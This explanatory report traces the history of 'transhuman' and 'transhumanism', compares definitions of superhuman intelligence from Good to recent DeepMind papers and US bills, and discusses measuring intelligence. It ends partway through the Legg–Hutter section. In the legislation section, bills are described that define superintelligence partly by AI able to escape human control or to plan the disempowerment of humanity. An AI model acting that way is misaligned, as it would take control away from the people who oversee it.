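# Transhuman Intelligence: What It Would Mean for a Mind to Be Substantially Smarter Than Human

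## What do transhumanism and transhuman mean?

Transhuman intelligence is mental ability substantially above the human level. It could belong to a computer program, a person with an altered brain, or a mind quite unlike any that exists now. Writers on the subject mostly expect it to arise through people or machines using intelligence to improve intelligence, then using the improved intelligence to do it again. Technical writing on the idea dates back to the 1960s.

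The adjective *transhuman* is related to *transhumanism*, the view that it is possible and desirable to use technology to extend human capacities, including intelligence, far beyond their present limits. A person can find that view repellent and still want to know whether a mind much smarter than a human could exist. But the two subjects share many authors and most of their vocabulary, and the words have changed meaning several times.

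### From Dante to the Transhumanist FAQ

Dante Alighieri coined the verb *trasumanar* in the early fourteenth century, for the first canto of his *Paradiso*. The entry *Trasumanar (neologism)* in the online commentary Danteworlds defines it as "to transhumanize, to pass beyond the human". Dante used the word in a religious sense, for his ascent to heaven, which by his account existing words could not describe. He likened the change in himself to that of Glaucus, a fisherman who became a god.

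The same was largely true of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. In 1949 he described liberty as everyone's chance of "trans-humanizing" himself by developing his potentialities to the full, and soon afterwards he wrote of humanity as a whole passing into "some sort of trans-humanity". He thought the goal of evolution was a single global consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) reports in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that this mixture of mysticism and science never caught on among transhumanists.

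The British biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word "transhumanism", although the Canadian philosopher William Douw Lighthall had used it in 1940. In his essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), Huxley proposed it as a name for the belief that the human species as a whole can transcend itself, "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He wanted to achieve this through better education, less ugly towns, a policy to hold back population growth, and techniques of spiritual development that people could learn much as they learn tennis. The essay does not mention brain implants or thinking machines. Huxley believed that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual capacity, and he wanted to help them develop more of it. He nevertheless expected the resulting way of life to be as different from the present one as the present one is from Peking man's.

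F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist who lectured at New York's New School for Social Research during the 1960s and later renamed himself FM-2030, made "transhuman" the name of a kind of person. It was short for "transitional human", someone whose technology, values and way of life linked them to a coming posthuman era. His book *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) contains questionnaires for rating the reader. The signs he looked for included prostheses, plastic surgery, heavy use of telecommunications, constant travel, androgyny and the rejection of traditional family values, but notably not unusual intelligence. Bostrom seems right to object that nobody ever satisfactorily explained why cosmetic surgery and frequent flying should bring anyone closer to posthumanity.

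The present meaning of "transhumanism" dates from a 1990 essay by Max More, a British-born philosopher who had moved to California. More recounts in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that he coined the term without knowing of Huxley's use, which came to light only years later. He applies it to philosophies of life that seek to use science and technology to continue and speed up "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form." He contrasts this with ordinary humanism, which tends to rely on education and culture alone to improve human nature. By that distinction, most of what Huxley proposed would count as humanism.

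A movement formed around the word. More and a colleague, Tom Morrow, had started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the institute they founded four years later ran conferences and a busy mailing list. In 1998 Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to stop transhumanism from seeming cultish. Two documents came with it, one of which, the Transhumanist Declaration, is a short consensus statement. In its 2009 version, the signatories envisage an end to ageing, "cognitive shortcomings", involuntary suffering and humanity's confinement to Earth. They also warn that misuse of new technologies could destroy most or all of what people value, and they extend their concern to all sentient beings, including future artificial minds.

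The longer document, *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), is a set of questions and answers. More than fifty people commented on its drafts. It defines transhumanism both as a movement whose members hold that people can use reason and technology to make human life radically better, and should want to, and as the study of the potential benefits and dangers of the relevant technologies. The first definition closely follows one that More (1998) had sent to a mailing list in *Defining "transhumanism", a new suggestion*. The association, now called Humanity+, still uses both definitions.

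### Two senses of "transhuman"

Bostrom's FAQ defines a *posthuman* as a possible future being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that it no longer clearly counts as human by today's standards. It could be an artificial intelligence, a human mind running on a computer, or a biological human after many small alterations. The word does not imply that ordinary humans have died out.

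A *transhuman* is a being somewhere in between. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Values* describes transhumans as transitional beings, or moderately enhanced humans. Nobody has fixed where the range begins. Medicine and computers already let people do things that would have astonished the ancients, and when Bostrom takes up the question of whether we are therefore transhuman already, he concludes that the concept is too vague for a definite answer. (A transhumanist is just someone who accepts transhumanism. Reporters, he complains, often suppose that transhumanists claim to be transhuman.)

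The adjective has a second sense, which concerns only ability. In this sense, a transhuman mind is a mind of any kind whose ability is substantially above that of humans. Either sense can apply without the other. Someone with several implants and an altered metabolism might be a transhuman in the first sense but no better at mathematics than an ordinary person. An AI that surpassed every human thinker would have a transhuman mind, but it would not be a human in transition because it was never human. The two senses also differ in degree, since a transhuman person is only partway to becoming posthuman, while a transhuman mind may have reached or passed the posthuman level, at least in intellect.

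From here on, "transhuman" describes minds and their level of ability. A human in transition is a "transhuman person".

### A value and a forecast

Transhumanism, as More and Bostrom define it, includes a judgement that enhancement would be good. The claim that minds much smarter than humans will exist is a forecast and needs separate support.

In October 1998, the economist Robin Hanson tried to define transhumanism by a forecast alone. He defined a transhumanist as someone who expects technology to change the world so much within a century or two that the people then alive will no longer be human in many respects. More (1998), in *Re: Defining Transhumanism*, objected that many transhumanists thought they might live to see the change themselves, and that someone who expected it to take 500 years would surely still be a transhumanist. More's main objection was that Hanson had left out the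 values, "the heart of this world-view". More thought that expectations about technology alone belonged to future studies. The next day, More nonetheless offered a value-free definition for anyone who needed one, which required only the view that such changes are possible within a couple of centuries.

Hanson had also asked where to find people who expect the change and think it terrible, if the forecast and the value are really distinct. More answered that there were some, but agreed that those who expected the change tended to favour it. Such people are easier to name now. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy urged researchers to give up work on AI, nanotechnology and genetics because of the dangers these fields would eventually bring. Bostrom's history describes a camp of *bioconservatives*, who oppose using technology to expand human capacities and who, he remarks, worry more that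 the technology will succeed than that it will fail.

It is a little harder to hold the transhumanist value with no belief about the future because, as More points out, nobody would bother to seek a posthuman life they thought impossible. But they need only think it possible, not likely. Bostrom states that transhumanism does not depend on the feasibility of superintelligence or of copying minds onto computers, and transhumanists disagree about whether progress in AI will ever bring sudden and dramatic change. A person can want better memory and longer lives for everybody without expecting that a superhuman mind will ever exist.

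Accepting the forecast does not require approving of it. Whether a transhuman mind can exist is a question about minds and engineering. Many of the people who first wrote about it hoped the answer was yes, which is a reason to check their arguments carefully but is not in itself evidence for either answer.

### Objections to the programme

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama has called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea. As Bostrom summarises his argument, citizens of a liberal democracy can claim equal rights and dignity only because they share some quality, which Fukuyama calls "Factor X" and leaves undefined, and enhancement could destroy that quality. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi propose making inheritable genetic modification a crime against humanity because they fear that posthumans might come to see ordinary humans as fit for slavery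 or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might strike first.

Bostrom replies that transhumanists agree such killing would be an atrocity, but deny that changing genes for health, memory or longevity is likely to lead to it. He concedes that creating a superintelligent machine without thorough risk analysis and adequate safeguards could deserve to be called a crime against humanity. In the FAQ, he also grants that enhancement might at first widen the divide between rich and poor, but he prefers progressive taxation and publicly funded enhancement to a ban.

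More's answer on equality is that transhumanists typically judge a being's moral status by its sentience, sapience and personhood, whatever its species, and give similar status to beings at similar levels. This works well enough between an ordinary human and a slightly improved one. It helps much less in the case Fukuyama has in mind, where the levels are far apart, because a rule about similar beings doesn't specify the relative status of dissimilar ones.

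Another objection is that transhumanism has roots in eugenics. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the current drive to build human-level AI back through transhumanism to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes persist in that drive. The historical link is real. Huxley was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and his 1957 essay calls for "quality of people, not mere quantity".

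Bostrom replies in the FAQ that transhumanists condemn both the coercion of the old eugenics movement and the racial and class assumptions behind it. His history reports that American authorities forcibly sterilised some 64,000 people between 1907 and 1963. The transhumanist programme would instead leave the decisions to individuals. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes it as making enhancement widely available, with each person having broad discretion over what to use and parents normally having the right to choose for their children.

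That addresses the objection about force, but it responds less well to the charge that some people are still ranking human traits, and by implication the humans who have them. Bostrom thinks one can argue that parents have a moral responsibility to use safe and effective embryo screening, and he acknowledges that some disability activists would call public subsidies for it eugenic. He replies that society may have a legitimate interest in whether children are born healthy. Readers will differ on whether that is enough. The dispute bears on whether anyone should pursue enhancement but doesn't affect whether transhuman minds are possible.

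### Intelligence, and the loop that might raise it

In this report, *intelligence* means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations, unless another meaning is given. The definition does not depend on how a mind works or what its goals are, so it can cover people, animals and machines. A program that plays perfect chess but can do nothing else has little intelligence in this sense.

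*IQ* is a narrower notion. A person takes tests of vocabulary, memory, pattern-finding and so on, and the testers compare the result with those of other people of the same age. They set the scale so that the average is 100 and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ is therefore a position within the human population, not an amount of intelligence, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70.

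In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported the pattern that underlies IQ: people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. The *general factor*, or *g*, is a statistical measure of what the different scores have in common. Researchers disagree about whether it corresponds to any single property of the brain. Psychologists arrived at both IQ and *g* by comparing humans with one another, so it is unclear what either would mean for a mind outside the human range or with a different pattern of strengths.

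*Artificial general intelligence*, or *AGI*, is an AI about as capable as a human at most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

An *upload* is a human mind copied from a brain and run on a computer. Nobody has made one. In the procedure Bostrom describes, technicians would first scan a particular brain in fine detail, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into microscopes. They would then use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons, and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves. Finally, they would run the whole structure on a powerful computer. If this worked, the original mind would exist as software, with its memory and personality intact. Transhumanists disagree about whether the upload would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived. Uploads are relevant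 here because software is easier to alter than tissue, so an uploaded mind would probably be easier to enhance.

Suppose that a team of researchers, using ordinary human intelligence, produces a mind somewhat better than their own at improving minds. That mind does the next round of research better than the team could have, and the mind it produces does the round after that. Bostrom adds in the FAQ that the smarter designers might also work faster than the original human ones, so each round could be shorter as well as more productive. This process is called *recursive intelligence enhancement*, or *recursive self-improvement* when an AI improves itself or designs its own successors.

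Humans could in principle improve themselves in repeated rounds, though some methods would be very slow. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that inheritable genetic enhancement would take at least forty or fifty years to produce a significant number of enhanced adults, which would complete only one round.

The loop is not guaranteed to go far. Each improvement might be harder to find than the last, and the gains might shrink until the process stalls not much above where it began. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo every human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the process an *intelligence explosion*.

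## How has a mind substantially smarter than human been defined?

Good (1965) based his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* on a definition of an *ultraintelligent* machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition specifies whom the machine is compared with (any man, however clever), on which tasks (all intellectual activities) and by what margin it must be ahead (far).

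Anyone who defines a mind above the human level has to specify the *comparison class*, the *range of tasks* and the *margin* of superiority. Everyday phrases such as "smarter than humans" leave all three open, so two people can agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent.

How demanding a definition is depends heavily on which humans the mind is compared with. A few people can prove a new theorem in number theory, though the median adult cannot. Designing an airliner and bringing it into service takes an organisation of thousands. Even "the best human" is ambiguous. It could mean one outstanding person or the best person at each task. In the second case, the mind has to beat the world chess champion at chess and the finest living novelist at novels, though nobody has ever been both. Good's wording implies this harder test, since his machine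 must outdo every man at everything that man does with his intellect.

### Ultraintelligent machines

Good's argument depends mainly on the range of tasks at which the machine surpasses humans, because that range includes designing machines. How far it surpasses them matters much less, since a machine only slightly better than the best human designers could also design a better machine.

Good never specified how far a machine would have to surpass humans to count as ultraintelligent. The closest he came was to estimate such a machine's value. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative.

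Good also thought that surpassing human intelligence would be cheap once machines could match it. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since having children was an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that its builders could make an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. An earlier essay, Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, contains a similar guess that once engineers could match the latent intelligence of a baby, they could match or exceed that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. On this view, the range of human intelligence is narrow, so a machine that reaches the low end will soon surpass the smartest humans.

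Good defined ultraintelligence only for machines, but when he came across an estimate that a whale's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, he remarked that perhaps some whales were ultraintelligent. He was probably joking, and neuron counts are poor evidence of ability, but the remark makes sense only if he thought of ultraintelligence as a level that different kinds of mind might reach.

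Good also saw that it could be hard to tell how many minds there were. In the 1962 essay, he expected machines to communicate with each other and act as one, an advantage over human committees, which rely on speech. If the communication were close enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.

### Superintelligence, and why a company does not qualify

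*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), first written in 1997, defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The comparison is still with the best individuals, and the margin is still large and unmeasured. Bostrom relaxed the range slightly, from all activities to practically every field, so one odd weakness would not disqualify a mind that was otherwise far ahead. But he explicitly included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a system that was brilliant at physics but hopeless with people would not qualify.

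Bostrom's definition covers any kind of hardware, such as a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. He leaves open whether the superintelligence would be conscious.

He does, however, exclude companies and the scientific community. Although they can do things that no individual can, he says they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

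The conversation example is a fair point about the range of tasks, since a body that takes months to answer a question will fail at anything that needs a quick reply. But it would not exclude a group whose members communicated fast enough. The claim that companies are not intellects is harder to assess because Bostrom does not define an intellect. He cannot mean that an intellect has no separately working parts, since he accepts a network of computers. Good's remark about tight communication suggests that the distinction may depend on how fast the parts exchange information. Office workers talk and write, which is slow compared with communication inside one brain, while linked computers might exchange information fast enough to act as a single mind. If so, the difference between a company and an intellect is a matter of degree.

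### Weak and strong transhumanity

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a nearly book-length plan for AI that would benefit people, defines *transhuman* in its glossary as "a level of ability substantially in advance of that possessed by humans". Eliezer Yudkowsky was then an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). His definition concerns only ability, unlike FM-2030's questionnaires, which gave heavy weight to prostheses and frequent flying.

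Yudkowsky distinguishes *weak transhumanity*, a difference in intelligence of roughly the same order as that between Einstein and the average human, from *strong transhumanity*, a difference like that between a human and a chimpanzee.

These comparisons are more informative than "far" or "much", but Yudkowsky does not say where to measure the margin from. If the starting point is the average person, Einstein was weakly transhuman, which is absurd for a level above what humans possess. It makes more sense to start from the top of the human range, so that a weakly transhuman mind would exceed Einstein by roughly as much as Einstein exceeded everyone else. For strong transhumanity the choice hardly matters, provided that the differences among humans are small compared with the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

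The range of tasks is missing as well. Einstein was far ahead of other people in physics, but no one supposes that he was equally far ahead at learning languages or running a business. A human's lead over a chimpanzee extends to nearly everything considered intellectual. A reader who took the Einstein comparison literally might therefore apply "weakly transhuman" to a mind that excelled in only one field.

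The same glossary defines *superintelligence* as ability "enormously", rather than "substantially", beyond that of humans. Yudkowsky again reports a weak and a strong form, similar to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's earlier distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. The weak form is human thought at enormously higher speed, while the strong form involves a difference like that between a human and a chimpanzee, a dog, or possibly a rock.

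The four labels do not form a consistent ranking. The gap between humans and chimpanzees appears under both strong transhumanity and strong superintelligence, so a mind that far above humans could be given either label. A weak superintelligence is only a very fast human and might never have a thought beyond an ordinary person's reach. A strongly transhuman mind would have many such thoughts, even though it has the lower-ranked label.

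Yudkowsky also passes on a numerical scheme, whose author he could not remember. It assigns names by multiples of human computing capacity, or "cognitive capacity":

- A *transhuman* mind has perhaps three or four times the capacity of a human.
- A *superintelligence* has perhaps a hundred or a thousand times the capacity of a human.
- A *Power*, a word borrowed from Vinge, has billions or trillions of times the computing power of Earth's entire population.

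Computing capacity limits what a mind can do on given hardware, but it doesn't determine how well the mind uses that hardware. A numerical definition based on capacity would be progress if ability rose with capacity in some known way. Yudkowsky points out that a desktop "rod logic", a hypothetical mechanical computer built from tiny diamond-like rods, would be enough for superintelligence under this scheme. By his figures, a one-kilogram version would perform about 10<sup>21</sup> instructions a second, ten thousand times an upper estimate of 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for a human brain. The machine would have the same capacity even if it were used only to sort a mailing list.

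The scheme also leaves most of the scale unnamed. The world had about six billion people in 2001, so a Power would start at around 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> times the capacity of one human. The weakest Power would therefore have several thousand trillion times the capacity of a superintelligence at a thousand times the human level.

Yudkowsky writes that even a transhuman mind in this scheme would be smarter than we are "and thus fundamentally incomprehensible". That doesn't follow for the weak kind, at least if Einstein is the model. Most people could not have discovered general relativity, but thousands of students learn it every year.

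### AI+ and AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers needed more exact terms to set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as numbered premises. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) defines three. *AI* is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as the most intelligent human is beyond a mouse.

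AI+ has the same comparison class as Good's ultraintelligence but requires no minimum lead. Good's phrase "far surpass" included a huge lead from the start. Chalmers names the two levels separately, so he can treat the step from a small lead to a huge one as a premise that needs support. He also states where to measure the lead from, which Yudkowsky had not.

The mouse comparison says that one mind is "as far beyond" a second as the second is beyond a third, so it requires comparing the distances between minds as well as ranking them. Chalmers recognises that his argument needs intelligence to be a real property on which systems can be compared. For the time being, he assumes a measure that gives every system a value. He doesn't specify a range of tasks, since the range is whatever the measure covers. He makes the measure depend only on behaviour, to avoid disputes about whether a machine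 really understands anything.

Chalmers also treats intelligence and speed as independent, so a mind that only runs faster is no more intelligent. In Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary, a copied human brain running at enormous speed is a weak superintelligence. Chalmers would count it as AI, as he does any working brain emulation, but would consider it no more intelligent than the person it was copied from.

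### Performance and percentiles

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave a new definition, which he called tentative, of a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in ...". His earlier definition had referred to "the best human brains" rather than "humans". He doesn't seem to have meant to lower the standard, because elsewhere in the book he writes of greatly outperforming the best current human minds.

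The change from "smarter" to "cognitive performance" has more effect, because a mind that thinks faster may perform better without having better thoughts. The book therefore counts sufficiently fast minds, and sufficiently capable systems made of many minds, as forms of superintelligence. The definition now covers every domain "of interest", so a superintelligence need not outperform people in domains that interest no one. Outperforming them in a single domain is still far from enough, and Bostrom notes that the chess program Deep Fritz does not qualify.

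*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses percentiles to define levels of AI performance. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile, and a "Virtuoso" system reaches the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The paper rates narrow and general systems separately, so a chess engine can qualify as a superhuman narrow system. It reserves the term *artificial superintelligence* for a system that is both superhuman and general.

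Percentiles make it unusually clear whom a system is being compared with, but they don't measure how far it surpasses the best human. A percentile, like an IQ, is a position in a human population, and there are no positions above the best human. A system that narrowly beat every person at a wide range of tasks would therefore reach the same top level as one as far ahead as Chalmers's AI++.

### Campaigners, companies and legislators

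These differences in definition mattered little outside academic argument until recently, when people began proposing to ban superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for prohibiting its development until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, released it on 22 October 2025, according to an Asia Times article by one of the statement's signatories.

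The demand itself contains no definition, but a paragraph of context describes the stated goal of many leading AI companies as building systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition in both the range of tasks and the margin over humans. "All humans" could mean each human individually or all humans working together. The first reading is the natural one, and it sets a much lower bar, because humanity can do many things that no single person can.

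Company heads use similar language. Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, writes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that if AGI is the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks, superintelligence is when it can go far beyond that. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a related threshold, "powerful AI", which requires a system to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. He doesn't specify how much smarter it must be, but he includes requirements that most definitions leave out, such as access to the interfaces available to a person working remotely, including video and mouse and keyboard control.

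American legislators have set the bar lower still. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. Under the bill, an artificial superintelligence is an AI that has, or could easily acquire through modification, all of these characteristics:

- It can enable a device or software to operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
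- It can enable a device or software to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially give a device or software the capacity to change or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

Because the senators use the word "match", a system need not exceed human ability to count as superintelligence. Their superintelligence is therefore roughly an AGI that can act on its own and might alter itself. They do not specify which humans it has to match, but this may not matter greatly in their bill, which would set up a federal testing programme and have officials study whether superintelligence is likely to arise.

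It matters more in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a year later. The bill, described in their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban developing or deploying a superintelligent system, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Again the system need only match human performance, but now across "a broad range" of domains instead of most. Hawley and Blumenthal made the capacity for self-modification a necessary part of superintelligence, while Sanders and Casar list it as one of several "precursor" characteristics that they would also ban.

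Their summary contains an alternative test, which a system meets if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This test doesn't compare the system's abilities with those of humans, so in principle a system could pass it with a few dangerous skills while being worse than most people at everything else.

A low bar is defensible in a law of this kind, since a ban that applied only once a system was far beyond human control might be impossible to enforce. But it means that "superintelligence" in the bill includes much that Good, Bostrom and Chalmers would place below it. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described the target as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains, which omits the systems that only match it. The same article reports that President Trump, speaking at the United Nations that week, said he would use "superintelligence"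 for AI in general because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake".

### Ten thousand experts and the technology of 2010

Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. It uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks.

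The comparison includes groups because one AI system may consist of millions of copies running at once. Anyone who compared such a system with a single person would first have to decide whether it was one mind or many, which Good left as a matter of definition. Requiring the system to outperform both individuals and groups makes that decision unnecessary.

They have in mind an idealised group that is well coordinated and can recruit from the entire human population. Its score on any task is the best it could achieve, whether with a team of the ideal size or with its single best member. This answers Bostrom's objection about conversation, since the group can have its best conversationalist speak for it.

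Genewein and colleagues make the bar more concrete by comparing an ASI with a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of coordinated experts, about as many as work in a specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology, education and textbooks available in 2010. An ASI must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 30,000, that means beating 300,000 person-years of expert work within one year.

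The definition includes a date because people with better tools and textbooks can do more, so a standard such as "better than humans" rises as technology improves. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task. If that were allowed, no system could count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues stipulate that the experts could not do this with the technology of 2010. There is some historical support for this, since the real world had far more than 30,000 scientists and engineers, who spent the decade after 2010 working on AI among much else and did not produce a superintelligence, although an ideally coordinated group might have got further.

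Fixing the date also means that the standard stays the same while people's tools improve, so a system might meet it and still be outperformed by a large organisation with newer technology, including AI of its own.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative that needs no date, the "human obsolescence" definition. A system would count as ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as it did together with a large group of humans. Such a system would be at least about as good as the group, because the humans could always set it aside and do the work themselves.

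They rejected it for two reasons. It might set a much higher bar, since humans working with AI could keep contributing long after the system had surpassed the 2010 experts. They also thought the name would be misleading, because humans would be far from obsolete. Even if people could add no cognitive work, someone would still have to use the system to produce things people find useful and worthwhile.

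Nobody can test a system directly against this bar, because nobody can isolate tens of thousands of experts with old computers for ten years. The bar is informal and meant to give a sense of scale. Its authors think a sharp threshold is unnecessary because they regard intelligence as a continuum, an idea they take from the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of performance across all computable tasks.

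### Four cases

The table compares the definitions by applying them to the same four examples: a chess engine that beats every human; an upload of an ordinary adult that runs a thousand times faster than a brain; a large present-day corporation; and an AI that works at ordinary speed and matches a good expert in every field, but is no better in any. Some of the verdicts are the writers' own, and the rest are inferences from their wording.

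| Definition | Chess engine | Fast upload | Large corporation | Expert-level AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent | No | Doubtful | No: not a machine | No |
| Bostrom, 1998: superintelligent | No | Doubtful | No: not an intellect | No |
| Yudkowsky: transhuman or above | No | Yes: weak superintelligence | Unclear | Arguably transhuman |
| Chalmers: AI+ or above | No | No | No: not artificial intelligence | Depends on how the measure treats breadth |
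| Bostrom, 2014: superintelligent | No | Yes | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues: top level | No: superhuman but narrow | Doubtful | No: not an AI | No: "Expert" level |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | Doubtful | No: not an AI | No |
| Genewein and colleagues: ASI | No | No | No: similar to the groups it must beat | No: between AGI and ASI |
| Sanders and Casar: banned | No | Probably, if an upload counts as AI | No: not an AI | Yes |

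The chess engine meets none of the definitions because they all cover a wide range of tasks. The corporation also meets none of them, but mostly because of rules about what kind of thing can qualify. Without those rules, its case would be stronger, since it can already build things that no individual could.

The definitions disagree most about the upload. It would have a thousand years of thinking time in one calendar year, so it would easily win any contest in which an ordinary person lacked only the time to do the work. Its speed would not help with a problem that an ordinary person could never solve, however long they had, and the doubtful verdicts reflect uncertainty about how many such problems there are. It would lose heavily to the 30,000 experts on labour alone, with 1,000 person-years against their 300,000.

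The expert-level AI is no better than a good cardiologist at cardiology or a good geologist at geology. But no human is a good cardiologist, geologist, tax lawyer and structural engineer at once, so the AI might outdo any individual on work that combines many fields, though a team of specialists could still match it. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they reserve the term for a higher level. It would not meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence, because some people would still be better than it in each field.

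## Can intelligence above the human level be measured?

Chalmers's definition of AI++, with its comparison to a mouse, works only if intelligence can be measured. Looser claims, such as that a mind is twice or a thousand times as smart as a human, also need a measure, because they make sense only if intelligence is a quantity, like length.

Speed of thought can be quantified. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of online reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find it in a tenth of the time. It is much less obvious how to multiply the quality of someone's thinking by ten, especially since there are different ways to improve it.

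### Order, distance and ratio

S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) gives the standard account of what numbers on a scale can express. An *ordinal* scale expresses only order. Mineralogists number minerals from 1 to 10 according to which scratches which, but the difference in hardness between 9 (corundum) and 10 (diamond) is far larger than between 8 and 9. On an *interval* scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as big as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, yet 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A *ratio* scale also has a true zero, so a number twice as large represents twice the quantity. Length is measured on a ratio scale, as is temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. In kelvins, 20°C is only about 3.5% hotter than 10°C.

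Some statisticians dislike this classification. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to guide the design of statistical software. It is still useful for checking what a claim means. *Discourse on measurement* applies it to a report that people in lower-income countries who received $10,000 gained "three times more happiness" than people in richer ones. That makes sense only if happiness has a ratio scale, and there is no evidence that it does. Calling one mind "twice as smart" as another likewise assumes a ratio scale for intelligence, and there is no evidence for that either.

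### What would an IQ of 300 mean?

IQ began as the ratio of a child's mental age to the child's actual age, which the German psychologist William Stern proposed in 1912, according to *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children*. The Stanford-Binet test of 1916 expressed this ratio as a percentage, so a six-year-old who performed like an average twelve-year-old had an IQ of 200. This makes little sense for adults, because a 40-year-old with an IQ of 200 would have to perform like a typical 80-year-old.

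Modern testers fit IQ scores to a bell curve around 100, usually with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. If the curve held for even the highest scores, the top scorer among eight billion people would have an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 300 would be more than 13 standard deviations above the average. On the curve, roughly one person in 10<sup>40</sup> would score that high, and only about 10<sup>11</sup> people have ever lived. A tester could extend the scale by writing harder questions, but would have to decide how many points each extra question was worth without a population to calibrate the scores against.

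Even within the human range, researchers disagree about whether IQ is an interval scale. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, says it is, while *A Misuse of IQ Scores* argues that it is ordinal at best. On an interval scale, a change from 100 to 103 would equal a change from 133 to 136, but Haier himself denies that these are the same, which favours the ordinal view. So IQ scores can't show whether one mind is as far above Einstein as Einstein was above the average person, and forecasts of IQ gains from embryo selection are subject to the same uncertainty.

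Haier wants a ratio scale of intelligence and says that none exists yet. One candidate he discusses, from the psychologist Arthur Jensen, is response time on standard mental tasks. Milliseconds have a true zero, as a ratio scale requires, and people who process information faster tend to be more intelligent. But that correlation is among humans, and it would be odd to conclude that a pocket calculator is smarter than a person because it responds faster.

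In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe a further problem with giving IQ tests to machines. Using the tests relies on the assumption that the test-taker is more than a collection of routines for answering common IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a human, or even an ape. But a programmer could build such a collection, and it might earn a respectable IQ while being almost useless at anything else.

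### A score across all computable tasks

Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that did not refer to humans. They describe every task as an exchange between an *agent* and an *environment*. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a more intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. Chess and almost any other game or problem fit the same framework.

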